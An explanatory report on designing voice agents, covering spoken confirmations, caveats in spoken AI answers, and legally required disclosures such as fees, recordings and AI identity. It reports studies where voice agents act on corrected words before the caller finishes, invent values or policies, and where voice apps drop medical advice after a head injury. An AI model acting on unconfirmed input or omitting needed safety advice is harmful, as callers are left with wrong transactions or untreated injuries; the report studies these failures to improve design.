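Alexa and Google Assistant also offered a "brief mode", which replaced the spoken "Okay" with a soft tone after commands such as switching on a light or playing music. This was sensible because "Okay" didn't repeat any details of the command. For a reminder, neither a tone nor "Okay" would reveal a mistake.

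### Voice agents that mishear or act too soon

Better speech recognition would reduce e and make many confirmations unnecessary, but recent voice agents still often get exact details wrong. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 200 short calls in which the agent had to collect details such as a name, address, date or medication. The agents' first version of a detail was wrong in 42 to 69% of cases. A text agent passed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty was in the speech.

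The agents could decide when to check an entry. The OpenAI and Google agents checked about 65% of their wrong entries and 50% of their correct ones, so their decisions to check were only weakly related to whether an entry was wrong. The xAI agent checked nearly every entry.

Only 24 to 37% of the wrong entries that the agents checked ended up correct, even though the simulated callers spelled accurately and corrected every faulty read-back. Agents often repeated the wrong value or made up a new one. Noticing an error is enough to stop a wrong payment, but the agent still needs the right amount to make the correct payment.

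When Ray and Barres instructed the agents to follow a fixed procedure of asking, spelling or reading back, correcting and confirming, success under normal conditions rose by 15 to 37 percentage points, and calls became 21 to 28 seconds longer. Even if the smallest gain came with the longest delay, the procedure would be worthwhile whenever a wrong record takes more than about three minutes to correct.

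Agents can also act before a caller has finished. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) describes a caller who says "fifty–sorry, fifteen" and an agent that places the order before it hears the correction. *Voice Agents* (2026) explains that full-duplex models make this easier because they can prepare an action while the user is still talking. In a simulation by Latif and colleagues, the agent acted on words the user had corrected in 38.6% of cases, but in only 2.4% when it waited for the end of the utterance before taking risky actions. The average delay was 0.44 seconds.

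Latif and colleagues also tested the agent on recordings of people talking to someone else. Without a separate check before each action, the agent carried out what it took to be commands in 41% of cases. With the check, it did so in 7 to 10% of cases, and it still served 83 to 85% of valid requests if its clarifying questions succeeded.

A completed task doesn't show that the agent asked the caller to confirm first. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) evaluated 12 voice systems on simulated customer-service calls. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of tasks but averaged only 0.36 out of 1 for faithfulness to its instructions and the facts. The faithfulness score falls when an agent skips a required confirmation, but also when it invents a policy or misstates a fee, so it doesn't show how often agents acted without asking.

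### When a confirmation can go

Removing a confirmation is good design when the caller will notice a mistake at once and can undo it faster than she could answer a question. It also makes sense when the system has other strong evidence that it is right. If the bank's customer pays the same landlord $415 every month, the system could accept that amount and ask for confirmation only when it recognizes a different one.

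A designer can often shorten the question instead. Latif and colleagues describe an agent that is unsure of a house number and asks "fifteen or fifty?" The bank's system could ask the same thing in about a second. A caller can't answer it with an automatic "yes", and her reply both reveals the error and supplies the correct number.

Removing a confirmation hides an error when callers can't see the result, as with a transfer, a reminder or a changed address. An offer to cancel doesn't solve this by itself. If a bank lets customers stop a transfer within a minute but never tells them the amount, a customer who wanted to send $415 won't know to cancel if the system recorded a different amount.

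Removing a confirmation can improve turn counts, call times and barge-in rates even if the confirmation was catching errors. To find out whether it was, the bank has to compare transfers with what callers requested, before and after the change. If removing a 3-second question causes one more mistake in every 600 calls, and that mistake takes the caller half an hour to fix, callers lose as much time as they save.

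## Caveats and safety advice in spoken answers

A caller can check a confirmation against what she has just said, but she usually can't tell when a caveat is missing. Researchers can look for missing caveats by giving an AI model the same problem by voice and in writing, then comparing the answers.

### One injury, described by voice and in text

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not the Same Protector* with an invented story of about 120 words. The speaker, who has been crying and swears while telling it, confronted someone for using a bottle of perfume without permission. The speaker made the first physical contact, and the quarrel ended in a fall down the stairs that left a bump on the forehead and a scraped elbow. The story doesn't state how serious the injuries are. British clinical guidance asks non-medical advisers to encourage anyone with concerns after a head injury, whatever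 its severity, to seek medical advice immediately, so a good answer should include that advice.

The researchers gave the story to four model families through each company's voice app, text app, and API, the direct connection developers use to build their own products. In July 2026, they collected 30 responses per family on each route, 360 in total. In the API tests, the models received recordings, except for Claude, which received a transcript and measurements of the voice, such as speaking rate and pitch, because its API didn't accept audio.

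| Model family | Median words: API | Voice app | Text app | Replies advising medical care: API | Voice app | Text app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 276 | 76 | 217 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Gemini | 45 | 44 | 404 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT | 84 | 113 | 118 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Grok | 106 | 42 | 388 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Every text and API reply told the user to get medical care, but only 81 of the 120 voice replies did. The drops for GPT and Grok are far too large to be chance. A drop from 30 to 25 is less certain, since a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in 20, but the count fell in all four model families.

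Two of the researchers also coded every response for four other behaviors: blaming the other person, expressing sympathy, advising the user to keep away from that person without first asking about the relationship, and asking whether the user was safe or hurt. The counts below, out of 30, are for the API, voice app and text app, in that order.

| Behavior | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
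| Blame | 26, 5, 21 | 0, 1, 29 | 0, 2, 7 | 6, 5, 30 |
| Sympathy | 30, 28, 30 | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 22, 17 | 30, 30, 30 |
| Advice to keep away | 22, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 26 | 0, 11, 23 | 10, 1, 21 |
| Safety question | 0, 22, 23 | 0, 8, 28 | 0, 15, 4 | 0, 4, 0 |

Lee and colleagues don't treat a higher count as better. A voice app that blames the other person less often may be more careful, since the speaker started the physical fight, but the missing medical advice is harder to defend.

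The coding required some judgment. One published voice reply from Claude counts as medical advice because Claude calls the injuries "concerning", although it then only asks whether the user is thinking of seeing a doctor. A stricter coder might have found even less advice in the voice replies.

### Budget or policy

Some shortening makes sense. At 160 words per minute, Grok's median text reply would take almost two and a half minutes to hear, compared with 16 seconds for its median voice reply. Lee and colleagues describe two ways spoken replies could end up omitting medical advice. On the **budget** account, the model leaves some content out because a short reply has less room. On the **policy** account, the model chooses what to include regardless of length, and may leave out the advice even when there is room for it.

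Voice replies with the advice tended to be longer than those without it. The median length was 85 words with the advice and 48 without it for Claude, 54 and 34 for Gemini, 140 and 26 for GPT, and 58 and 38 for Grok. That fits the budget account, though including the advice also makes a reply longer.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless favor the policy account, mainly because of GPT. Its voice and text replies had similar median lengths, 113 and 118 words, yet nine of the 30 voice replies lacked the advice. But those nine were typically just 26 words long. The researchers mention this difference and suggest that the model chooses length and content together. That may be right, but then the similar medians can't rule out length as the cause. Some of the very short replies might have been remarks to fill time before a fuller answer, since one of GPT's longer voice replies opens with "Let me check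 something real quick."

Gemini provides better evidence against a strict budget. Its API replies were as short as its voice replies, but all 30 included the advice, and the shortest had only 25 words. The voice replies that left it out had a median of 34 words. Almost any of the replies had room for the eight words that one Gemini voice reply used, "please consider seeking medical attention for your injuries", which take three seconds to say.

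Grok expressed sympathy in all 30 voice replies and advised medical care in 10. The most plausible explanation may be that the voice setting makes replies shorter and the model's habits determine what is cut. Allowing longer replies would help if space is the problem, but it might only produce more sympathy if the model gives medical advice a low priority.

An experiment could separate the accounts by using one version of a model and controlling the length of its replies.

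| Condition | Budget account predicts | Policy account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies limited to 40 words | Advice often disappears | Advice stays |
| Voice replies of 120 words | Advice returns | Advice is still often missing |

*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) comes close to the first condition, though it measured questions instead of advice. Two text models, instructed to keep their replies brief, asked their partner a question in 68 to 90% of runs of one task. Full-duplex speech models did so in 16 to 39%, although two of them were built on one of the text models. The instruction evidently didn't stop the text models from asking, so something else probably explains why the speech models asked less often.

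Developers also ask for brevity directly. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes an appointment-booking agent that gives shorter answers by voice than in text to reduce delay, but uses the same safety mechanisms for both. Bogavelli and colleagues score voice agents on whether a listener could absorb each turn in one hearing. Both aims are reasonable, but neither determines which sentences to keep when an answer is shortened.

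### Limits of the comparison

The three routes differed in more than speech and text. For Gemini, GPT and Grok, the API tests used different models from the apps. For example, Gemini's API replies came from 3.1 Flash-Lite and its app replies from 3.5 Flash, which weakens the comparison between its equally short replies. The apps probably also had system instructions from their makers that the researchers couldn't see. GPT's app replies came through a task-oriented ChatGPT interface called WORK instead of the standard chat, and OpenAI had changed the models behind ChatGPT's voice mode nine days before the tests began. The GPT results may therefore not apply to ordinary voice chats then or now.

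All the results come from one story in one language, and each conversation ended after the first reply. A voice app that asked "Are you hurt?" might have advised seeing a doctor in its next turn. The researchers didn't measure whether people who heard the advice would follow it.

The study doesn't show that interruption data caused the loss. A reward that penalizes barge-ins could produce this pattern, but so could a system instruction to keep replies short or training on casual conversation. Lee and colleagues didn't examine how any of the models were trained.

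### Other comparisons of speech and text

A model may also leave out advice because it didn't make full use of a spoken question. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) found that one model, Muse, succeeded in 32.4% of conversations when it worked directly from the audio and 58.6% when it worked from its own transcripts. It could evidently recognize many of the words but used them less effectively when working directly from the audio.

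Asking a question aloud can affect safety even when the answer is written. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants for wearable devices and found that most models did worse on safety understanding when the user's question was spoken. The drops were smaller for closed commercial models, and one open model went against the trend.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance*, Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit (2026) tested three open-weight models on questions about emergency alerts and found vaguer advice when the questions were spoken. The questions came from people such as a mother with a toddler or an older person with dementia. When the person with dementia typed a question about a dust advisory, Audio Flamingo 3 recommended staying indoors, closing the windows, using an air filter and wearing a mask outside. When the question was spoken,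 its answer was that "the elderly individual should follow safety protocols", possibly ask a healthcare provider and stay informed. That wording suggests the answer was vague because the model was describing a recording instead of answering the person in it, not because it was trying to be brief.

The study is small, one person recorded all the questions, and there were no significance tests. Its scores for how closely the answers matched are also hard to interpret without knowing how much two answers to the same typed question would differ.

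Poor understanding of speech is unlikely to explain most of the loss in Lee and colleagues' study, because three of the four families also received recordings through their APIs and advised medical care every time.

Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, better isolated the effect of replying in speech rather than text. They spoke to the same OpenAI model in the same synthetic voice and varied only whether it replied in speech or text. In each of 38 scripts, a distressed user made six remarks and then asked the model to check in every day or to act as a therapist. The model agreed in 58% of spoken replies and 63% of written ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In scripts about self-harm and suicide, it agreed more often in writing. So replying by voice didn't make the model less safe on this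 measure, though the scores don't show how often it mentioned a crisis line.

In another part of the study, accuracy on 500 medical exam questions was 3.4 percentage points lower with audio than with text, and 5.1 points lower when the user expressed fear in words such as "I'm really scared about this". Small losses like these could affect many people, because users seem to bring more emotional matters to voice. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), most automatic indicators of emotional use appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

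*VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests about as reliably in speech as in text, and Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate rose from 82.5% to 92.1%. Audio can also improve safety when the way a person speaks should change what the system does. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 23 systems in such situations and found that the rate of unsafe actions was 12 percentage points lower when systems received the audio than when they received their own transcripts of it.

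These results are encouraging, but refusing a harmful request is a different skill from giving a caveat. Refusing depends on identifying what the user is asking for, while a caveat requires the model to add something the user didn't ask about. A company could therefore test refusals thoroughly and still miss the kind of loss Lee and colleagues found.

In OpenAI's *GPT-Live* safety report, the main new voice model scores 0.96 for handling self-harm, up from 0.89 for the older voice model, and 0.90 for mental health, the same as the older model. These scores compare voice models with each other, so they don't show whether a person who types would get better advice.

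Whether an answer is spoken or written may matter more than whether it comes from an app or an API. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), written answers from ChatGPT and from OpenAI's API recommended similar levels of care for the same 50 health questions. Published comparisons of spoken and written advice about money are hard to find, so it is unclear whether a bank's caveats would also be lost in spoken answers.

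### The case for fewer caveats

Written answers have been losing caveats too, mostly explicit disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one model from 2022 to 0.97% for those from 2025. The researchers consider this dangerous and want a disclaimer in every medical answer.

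They did not count advice to see a doctor, however, and that remained common. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, rated 908 written answers to real patients' questions on a five-point scale:

1. No disclaimer or referral.
2. A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor."
3. Advice to see a professional if symptoms last or get worse.
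4. Advice to see a professional.
5. Advice to do so urgently.

About 97% of the answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and the advice became stronger as the cases became more urgent. Length made almost no difference to how strong the advice was. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 215 words and Grok 3 averaged 785, but both gave advice at one of the top two levels in 89% of answers. Even 215 words would take 80 seconds to say, so these results don't show what happens in a 40-word reply.

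A patient loses little if a spoken answer drops "I am not a doctor" but keeps "see a doctor today". General disclaimers are also a poor guide to which answers are risky. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, whether DeepSeek's answers carried a disclaimer had almost no relationship to how often they were potentially harmful. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of advice on back pain, 82.8% of answers to text questions carried a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers to questions with images. All the answers were written, so limited speaking time can't have caused the difference.

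People may also ignore warnings they have seen many times. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short written passages about finance, medicine and AI, with or without a disclaimer. On a five-point scale, they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.23 to 3.40, depending on its position and style, and at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer. Some participants took a warning that the AI might be wrong as a sign of honesty and trusted it more. The rating for an absent disclaimer suggests that people can't report this influence accurately, so the study is only weak evidence that disclaimers don't work.

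Too much caution can also send people to a doctor unnecessarily. Three of the four models that Reis and colleagues tested usually recommended seeing a professional even for low-urgency problems, which the researchers defined as ones that could wait or allow self-care. But a chatbot can be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others, and adding the same warning to every answer would fix neither problem. Natural Tucson's *potential risks of using chatbots for medical advice* (2026) reports on a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 35% of non-urgent cases and failed to recommend urgent care in 48% of emergencies.

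### When a question is better than advice

A good follow-up question can establish which advice a caller needs. Many people don't know which facts matter. *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* describes an experiment in which AI models identified the medical condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full scenario. When ordinary people described the same scenarios to them, the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. In what appears to be a report on the same study, The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributes about half the mistakes to users, who left out important symptoms or gave too little information. (OpenAI responded that its newer models are much better at health questions.)

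The safety questions in voice replies are a reason not to judge the voice apps by their medical advice alone. Fifteen of GPT's 30 voice replies included a question about the user's safety, compared with 4 of its 30 text replies. Its published voice reply includes questions about whether the user feels dizzy, nauseous or unusually drowsy, or lost consciousness. The answers could change the advice from "see a doctor today" to "call an ambulance". Grok's published voice reply ends with a vaguer question, whether the user needs help with "checking if you need medical attention or just talking it out". An injured person may not know the answer, and the question doesn't indicate what would make the injury serious.

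Questions generally didn't replace the missing advice. Grok lost the most advice, yet only four of its voice replies included a safety question. A question also doesn't help a caller who hangs up or is interrupted before answering. A spoken reply often has time for both advice and a question. "Get your head checked today. Did you pass out?" takes less than four seconds, and the caller has heard the advice even if the call ends there.

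### Telling a needed caveat from padding

A caveat belongs in a spoken answer if hearing and understanding it would change what a reasonable caller does in a way that leaves her better off. Whether it would depends on the caller as well as the caveat, as these invented cases show.

| Caveat | Caller's situation | What she might do differently | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm an AI, not a doctor." | She chose to use an AI app | Nothing | No |
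| "Get that bump checked today." | She was planning to sleep it off | See a doctor | Yes |
| "The money may not arrive until tomorrow." | Her rent is due today | Pay another way | Yes |
| "The money may not arrive until tomorrow." | She is paying a bill due next month | Nothing | No |
| "You'll lose this month's interest if you withdraw before Friday." | She can wait until Monday | Wait | Yes |

A caveat can also affect what the caller does later if things get worse, as long as it tells her what to look for. *Risk-centered benchmarking of large language models for AI-enabled counseling*, a study of advice on thyroid eye disease, recommends warnings that name the danger signs and state when to seek care. A caller can act on "Go to the emergency room if you start vomiting or can't stay awake" but not on "this information may be incomplete."

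Like a confirmation, a caveat can be worth including even if very few callers act differently because of it, since one missed head injury can do far more harm than delaying every other caller by a few seconds.

The company can check its judgment by describing the same situation to two groups of people, playing the answer with the caveat to one group and without it to the other, and asking everyone what they would do next. This would resemble Rolandi's comparison of prompts but measure people's decisions instead of how quickly they replied. If both groups made the same choices, the company would still need to ask what people thought the caveat meant before cutting it, because the group that heard it may have misunderstood it.

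The hardest cases arise when the system lacks information about the caller's situation. The bank's records show that Hill Street Rentals is a new payee, but they may not show that the rent is due today. The system could ask, "Does this have to arrive today?", but giving the caveat takes about as long and doesn't require an answer. A short caveat is usually worth including when the possible harm is serious.

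This test applies to caveats, not disclosures, because a caller may have a right to hear about a fee even if she would have paid it anyway.

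## Disclosures that callers are owed

The bank's customer has a right to know about the $12 fee, the recording and the AI voice, even if she doesn't mind them.

A high barge-in rate on a disclosure is a reason to reword or move it, but not to drop it, because the bank can't tell in advance which callers would object to what it discloses. If 95 of 100 callers talk over a recording notice, the other five may include someone who would rather hang up than discuss her debts on tape. Also, a company that has to state a fee aloud on every call has a reason to keep the fee reasonable, which helps even the callers who never listen.

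### Costs and terms in sales calls

Some of the most detailed duties for spoken disclosures come from the Telemarketing Sales Rule (TSR), which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. According to the FTC's guide *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?*, a telemarketer who calls a consumer must name the seller, say that the purpose is to sell something and describe what is on offer before making any sales pitch. The seller must also disclose the total cost, the quantity and any important restrictions before the consumer agrees to pay or gives payment details. Each violation can cost the company $53,088.

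The rule also requires spoken disclosures to be delivered at an understandable pace, in the same language, tone and volume as the sales offer, so that ordinary consumers can easily hear and understand them. The FTC sets no words-per-minute limit. The disclosure is meant to come across as effectively as the pitch, so a speaker who describes the product in a warm, unhurried voice but mumbles the price would fail to comply.

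The customer's rent transfer falls outside this rule, which doesn't cover banks or calls that consumers make without a prompt from the seller. But the rule would apply if an outside company working for the bank tried to sell her something once the transfer was done. Suppose its voice system makes this invented offer:

> "This is a sales offer from Safe Name for identity monitoring. It's free until January 4th. On that day we start charging your checking account fifteen dollars a month, unless you cancel at 555-0142."

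This takes about 15 seconds at 160 words per minute. It names the seller, the purpose and the product, and includes the three facts the rule requires for a free trial: that she will pay unless she acts, when the charge comes, and how to avoid it.

If she says "sure" after "January 4th", six seconds in, she has agreed only to something free, and the rule makes it hard to treat that as a sale. When a company offers a free trial and already has the means to charge the customer's account, it must get her express agreement to the charge, have her supply the last four digits of the account number, and record the whole transaction. The company can't read her the digits and ask whether they are right. She has to supply them herself because, as with "fifteen or fifty?", she can't answer by reflex. Even in sales without a free trial, where the requirements are less strict, the FTC doesn't accept silence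 or an "uh-huh" as agreement.

### Debts and recordings

In the United States, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act requires a debt collector to disclose in its first communication, even if that is a phone call, that it is trying to collect a debt and will use any information it obtains for that purpose. In later communications, it must disclose that it is a debt collector. The law also generally bars the collector from discussing the debt with anyone other than the debtor, so a voice system has to delay the notice briefly while it finds out who has answered.

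Recording rules depend more on where the caller is. US federal law generally lets a company record a call if one party consents, and that party can be the company, but California generally requires everyone's consent. When a telemarketer needs permission to record, the FTC lets it ask before recording starts. If it had to name the seller or explain the call to get permission, it must repeat that information once recording begins. The FTC requires the repetition as evidence, even though people then hear the disclosure twice.

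### Telling people that the voice is an AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). It requires providers of interactive AI systems to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. A company that builds a voice agent for its own use counts as a provider. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

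The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call for an explicit spoken statement at the start of a phone call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". It isn't enough for the system to call itself an "assistant" or to use a special tone. A single prominent notice will usually do, but reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, which include financial advice, health advice and complaints. The system must also disclose that it is an AI if the caller asks or seems confused about it.

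The European Commission also warns against overdoing this. Disclosures should be proportionate, partly because people stop noticing notices that they meet everywhere.

Voice systems already on the market had to comply on August 2. Providers of older systems had until December 2, 2026 to add a machine-readable mark to the audio their systems generate, but callers can't hear that mark, so it doesn't replace the spoken notice. The duty to inform doesn't cover simple automated systems that use no AI, or cases where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are talking to an AI. A company would struggle to rely on the second exception for a natural-sounding voice on the phone.

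In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls using artificial or recorded voices. The ruling concerns consent to calls that companies place. It doesn't require a bank to tell customers who call in that the voice is an AI, although state laws may add duties.

### When the caller talks over the disclosure

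Suppose the bank's system says "I'm an AI, and we're rec–" and the customer breaks in with "I need to send my rent." The prompt stops and the system moves on to the transfer. She has probably heard that she is talking to an AI, but not that the bank is recording the call.

The bank could argue that it did its part by giving the caller a chance to listen, even if she chose to talk instead. A shop that prints a price in clear type has likewise disclosed it even if the buyer never looks. The FTC standard gives this argument some support because it describes how the seller must speak, not what the consumer must take in.

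The comparison with print is weak in two ways, though. The buyer can look at the printed price again, but the bank's software cut the notice off. The caller also may not have chosen to interrupt, since many recorded barge-ins are false. A false barge-in, such as one triggered by a cough, seems a poor reason to release a company from a legal duty.

The EU guidelines favor the caller more. They don't treat a notice as clear if people can easily miss it "under normal exposure or interaction conditions". Interrupting is normal on the phone, so a notice is easy to miss if interrupting the greeting can cancel it.

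The European Commission says that if a company can foresee that some people will miss the beginning of AI-generated content such as a deepfake, a disclosure only at the beginning doesn't adequately inform them, and the company should add a later one where possible. The passage isn't about phone calls, but its reasoning easily applies to them. The guidelines also recommend reminders on longer calls "in case of interruptions", which could equally mean a caller talking over the system or a break in the session, such as a dropped line.

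One US court's reasoning supports the same conclusion for recorded calls. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court explained that a business doesn't break the state's law if it adequately advises callers at the outset that it will record them, since anyone who objects can end the call. A caller who missed the notice doesn't know she has this choice. But the court wasn't considering an interrupted notice, so a company could still dispute that conclusion.

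Neither the FTC's standard for delivery nor the EU guidelines provide a rule for a disclosure that breaks off halfway. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duty has applied for only four months.

The law does not always allow a system to make every disclosure impossible to interrupt. Under US rules, a recorded sales message must offer a way to opt out of further calls right after the opening disclosures, and the opt-out must work at any time during the message. Once someone uses it, the system must add the number to the seller's do-not-call list and hang up immediately, so that person misses the rest of the message but hasn't bought anything.

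If an interruption keeps a fact from being spoken, the safest approach for the bank is to state it before it matters. But if the customer interrupts after "plus a twelve-dollar same-day fee", she has already heard the charge even though the prompt didn't finish, and playing the sentence again would only annoy her.

### Shorter risk statements in drug advertisements

The closest experiments on shortening a required disclosure come from advertising. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require prescription drug advertisements on television, radio or telephone systems to disclose the drug's major side effects. The list can be long, and critics worry that it obscures some important risks and omits others.

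FDA officials and the research institute RTI International tested a possible answer, keeping only the serious and actionable risks and adding a sentence saying that there are others. Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018), in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, recruited 1,500 US adults who reported having depression, insomnia or high cholesterol, 500 for each condition. Each person watched one of four versions of a real television advertisement for a drug for their condition, with either the full or the shortened list of risks, and with or without the added sentence. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*, reports how many risks each version contained and where the shorter list helped.

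| Drug and group | Risks in full list | Risks in short list | Recall of the serious, actionable risks | Recognition of those risks | Recognition of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilify, depression | 17 | 8 | Better with short list | Better with short list | Better with short list |
| Lunesta, insomnia | 11 | 6 | Better with short list | Better with short list | Better with short list |
| Crestor, high cholesterol | 6 | 4 | Better with short list | No significant difference | No significant difference |

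Cutting helped least with the list that was already short, although the drugs and the people differed too. According to Fierce Pharma's *Surprise*, FDA researcher Kit Aikin said the shorter statement didn't change viewers' intentions to try the drug or learn more about it.

The added sentence didn't interfere with what people took in about risks and benefits. But only 63 to 70% of viewers recognized it afterward (corrected for response bias), so many may have thought they had heard every risk. The recall results also cover only the risks that stayed in, and viewers couldn't learn about the nine risks missing from the short Abilify list.

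For *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) played a real audio advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta to 804 people. Half heard the full 78-second advertisement, and the others heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects.

People who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe overall. The researchers call this dilution. Listeners seem to average the risks, so mentioning dry mouth makes a stroke sound less serious. The difference was small (0.17 standard deviations), but it rose to 0.29 when the researchers pooled six experiments, most of them using print, with 2,855 people in total.

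Yet those who heard the full version remembered more of the major side effects, an average of 3.18 compared with 2.78. This is the opposite of what Betts and colleagues found, and the gap is too large to be chance. The reason is unclear, though the experiments made quite different cuts. One removed up to half of the risks from a television advertisement, and the other removed three seconds of sound. Together they suggest that a shorter list can make the serious risks stand out, but not that it always makes them easier to remember.

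Emphasizing the major side effects may work as well as cutting the minor ones. In a print experiment, Sivanathan and Kakkar listed every side effect but put the major ones in large, bold red type. People who read this list judged the drug to be as risky as people who read only the major ones did. Changing the order alone made no significant difference. A spoken message can't use red type, but it can introduce the serious risks separately. In *Content of Risk Information in the Major Statement* (2017), FDA asked for comments on such introductions, for example one saying that a drug can cause severe, life-threatening reactions.

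That notice also proposes wording for the added sentence: "This is not a full list of risks and side effects", followed by advice to talk to a health care provider and read the patient labeling. The full wording has 25 words and takes about nine seconds to say. The three minor side effects in the Cymbalta advertisement took three seconds, so replacing them with this warning would have made the advertisement longer. The approach saves time only when the list it replaces is long.

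Stakeholders also disagreed about which risks to keep. The FDA suggested keeping any risk that was life-threatening, serious *or* actionable (one that patients could recognize and do something about). Brennan (2017), in *Stakeholders Weigh FDA Proposal to Limit Risk Info in DTC Advertisements*, reports that the drug industry group PhRMA wanted only risks that were both serious *and* actionable. This would leave out a grave side effect that gives no warning and has no remedy, even though patients can act on that risk by not taking the drug. The consumer group Public Citizen called the whole proposal "fundamentally incomplete and flawed" and wanted stricter enforcement instead.

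None of this research involved people who could interrupt or who had to agree to something immediately. It is useful for a phone line that has to read out a dozen terms. It gives the bank no reason to leave its $12 fee out of the prompt, because there is no list of terms in which callers could miss it.

### Shortening without removing, rushing or postponing

Suppose the bank's opening notice is "Before we get started, I'd like to let you know that for quality and training purposes this call may be recorded, and that I'm an AI-powered virtual assistant." It has 28 words and takes 10.5 seconds. "I'm an AI, and we're recording this call" gives the same two facts in eight words and three seconds. At the interruption rate of 0.03 per second from the earlier worked example, 27% of callers would cut off the long notice and 9% the short one, so more callers would hear all of the short one.

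The bank could save another second or two with "I'm your virtual assistant." Callers would find that just as pleasant, but it removes both disclosures. The European Commission also lists "assistant" as too vague.

Speeding up a notice keeps all its words but makes them harder to follow. Even at double speed, the long notice would take just over five seconds, longer than the short one takes at a normal pace.

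Postponing a disclosure can be harmless or can defeat its purpose, depending on the deadline.

| Disclosure | Latest moment |
|---|---|
| That a telemarketer is making a sales call | Before the pitch |
| Cost and terms in a telemarketing sale | Before the consumer agrees to pay or gives payment details |
| Recording, where the caller's consent is necessary | Before the recording starts |
| That the voice is an AI, in the EU | The first interaction |
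| That a US debt collector is calling | During the first call, if that is the first contact |

The bank should mention the $12 fee just before the customer agrees to the payment, when she can weigh it against waiting a day, rather than in its greeting, before she has asked for a transfer. For sales under the telemarketing rule, the FTC allows the seller to give the cost in writing, so a text message could replace the spoken price if it arrived before the consumer agreed to pay and she could easily connect it with the offer. A text message after the payment would save the same few seconds of speech but arrive too late to help her decide.

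## Keeping needed content in short, interruptible speech

### Blocking interruptions

The bank could switch barge-in off while the needed content plays. Nuance recommends this for crucial prompts. Smallest.ai's *Interruption Handling*, a guide for newer voice agents, recommends it for payment confirmations, legal disclaimers, safety information and one-time codes. LiveKit's software, described in its *Turns overview*, lets a developer block interruptions during a single utterance.

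If interruptions are blocked, a caller who stays on the line is played the whole prompt, but she may not listen to it. If she says "yes" after the fee and the voice continues, she may repeat herself over the caveat, because she can't tell a blocked prompt from a system that failed to register her answer. Pieraccini, Woudenberg and Zeljkovic (2012) argue in a patent for telephone systems, *Methods and apparatus for enforcing caller listening behavior*, that callers become confused and irritated when they can interrupt some prompts but not others. Avaya's 2006 page *Dial through and barge-in* also warns that mixing the two could cause confusion. The concern is plausible, but neither source gives data on it.

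Blocking interruptions also delays corrections. In the bank's 22-word prompt, the customer hears the wrong amount within two seconds, but with barge-in off she would have to wait another six to object. Smallest.ai's advice therefore makes more sense for a receipt read out after a payment than for a check before it.

Blocking interruptions does less harm when the block is short. For error messages, Avaya suggests blocking interruptions only during the opening words, such as "Sorry. Please enter...". The bank could do so only during "It may not arrive until tomorrow", which takes just over two seconds. LiveKit's software has a setting to keep or discard what a caller says while interruptions are blocked. If it keeps the audio, the system can respond to "wait, fifteen" as soon as the sentence ends.

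### The SpeechCycle method

Pieraccini and colleagues propose a way to let callers interrupt every prompt and still hear the important ones. They filed their application in January 2007, and the US patent office granted the patent to the company SpeechCycle in May 2012. The method works like this:

1. A designer marks certain prompts as important.
2. If the caller speaks during one of them, the system stops the prompt and runs speech recognition on her words.
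3. If she has said a reserved word or phrase, such as "operator" or "help", the system acts on it, for example by transferring her to a person.
4. Otherwise, the system plays a short message to reassure her that it is listening and explain that she needs to hear something important first.
5. It then replays the prompt from the beginning or plays a modified version.

The designer can limit how many times a caller may interrupt a prompt. Once the caller reaches the limit, the system can play the whole prompt with barge-in off.

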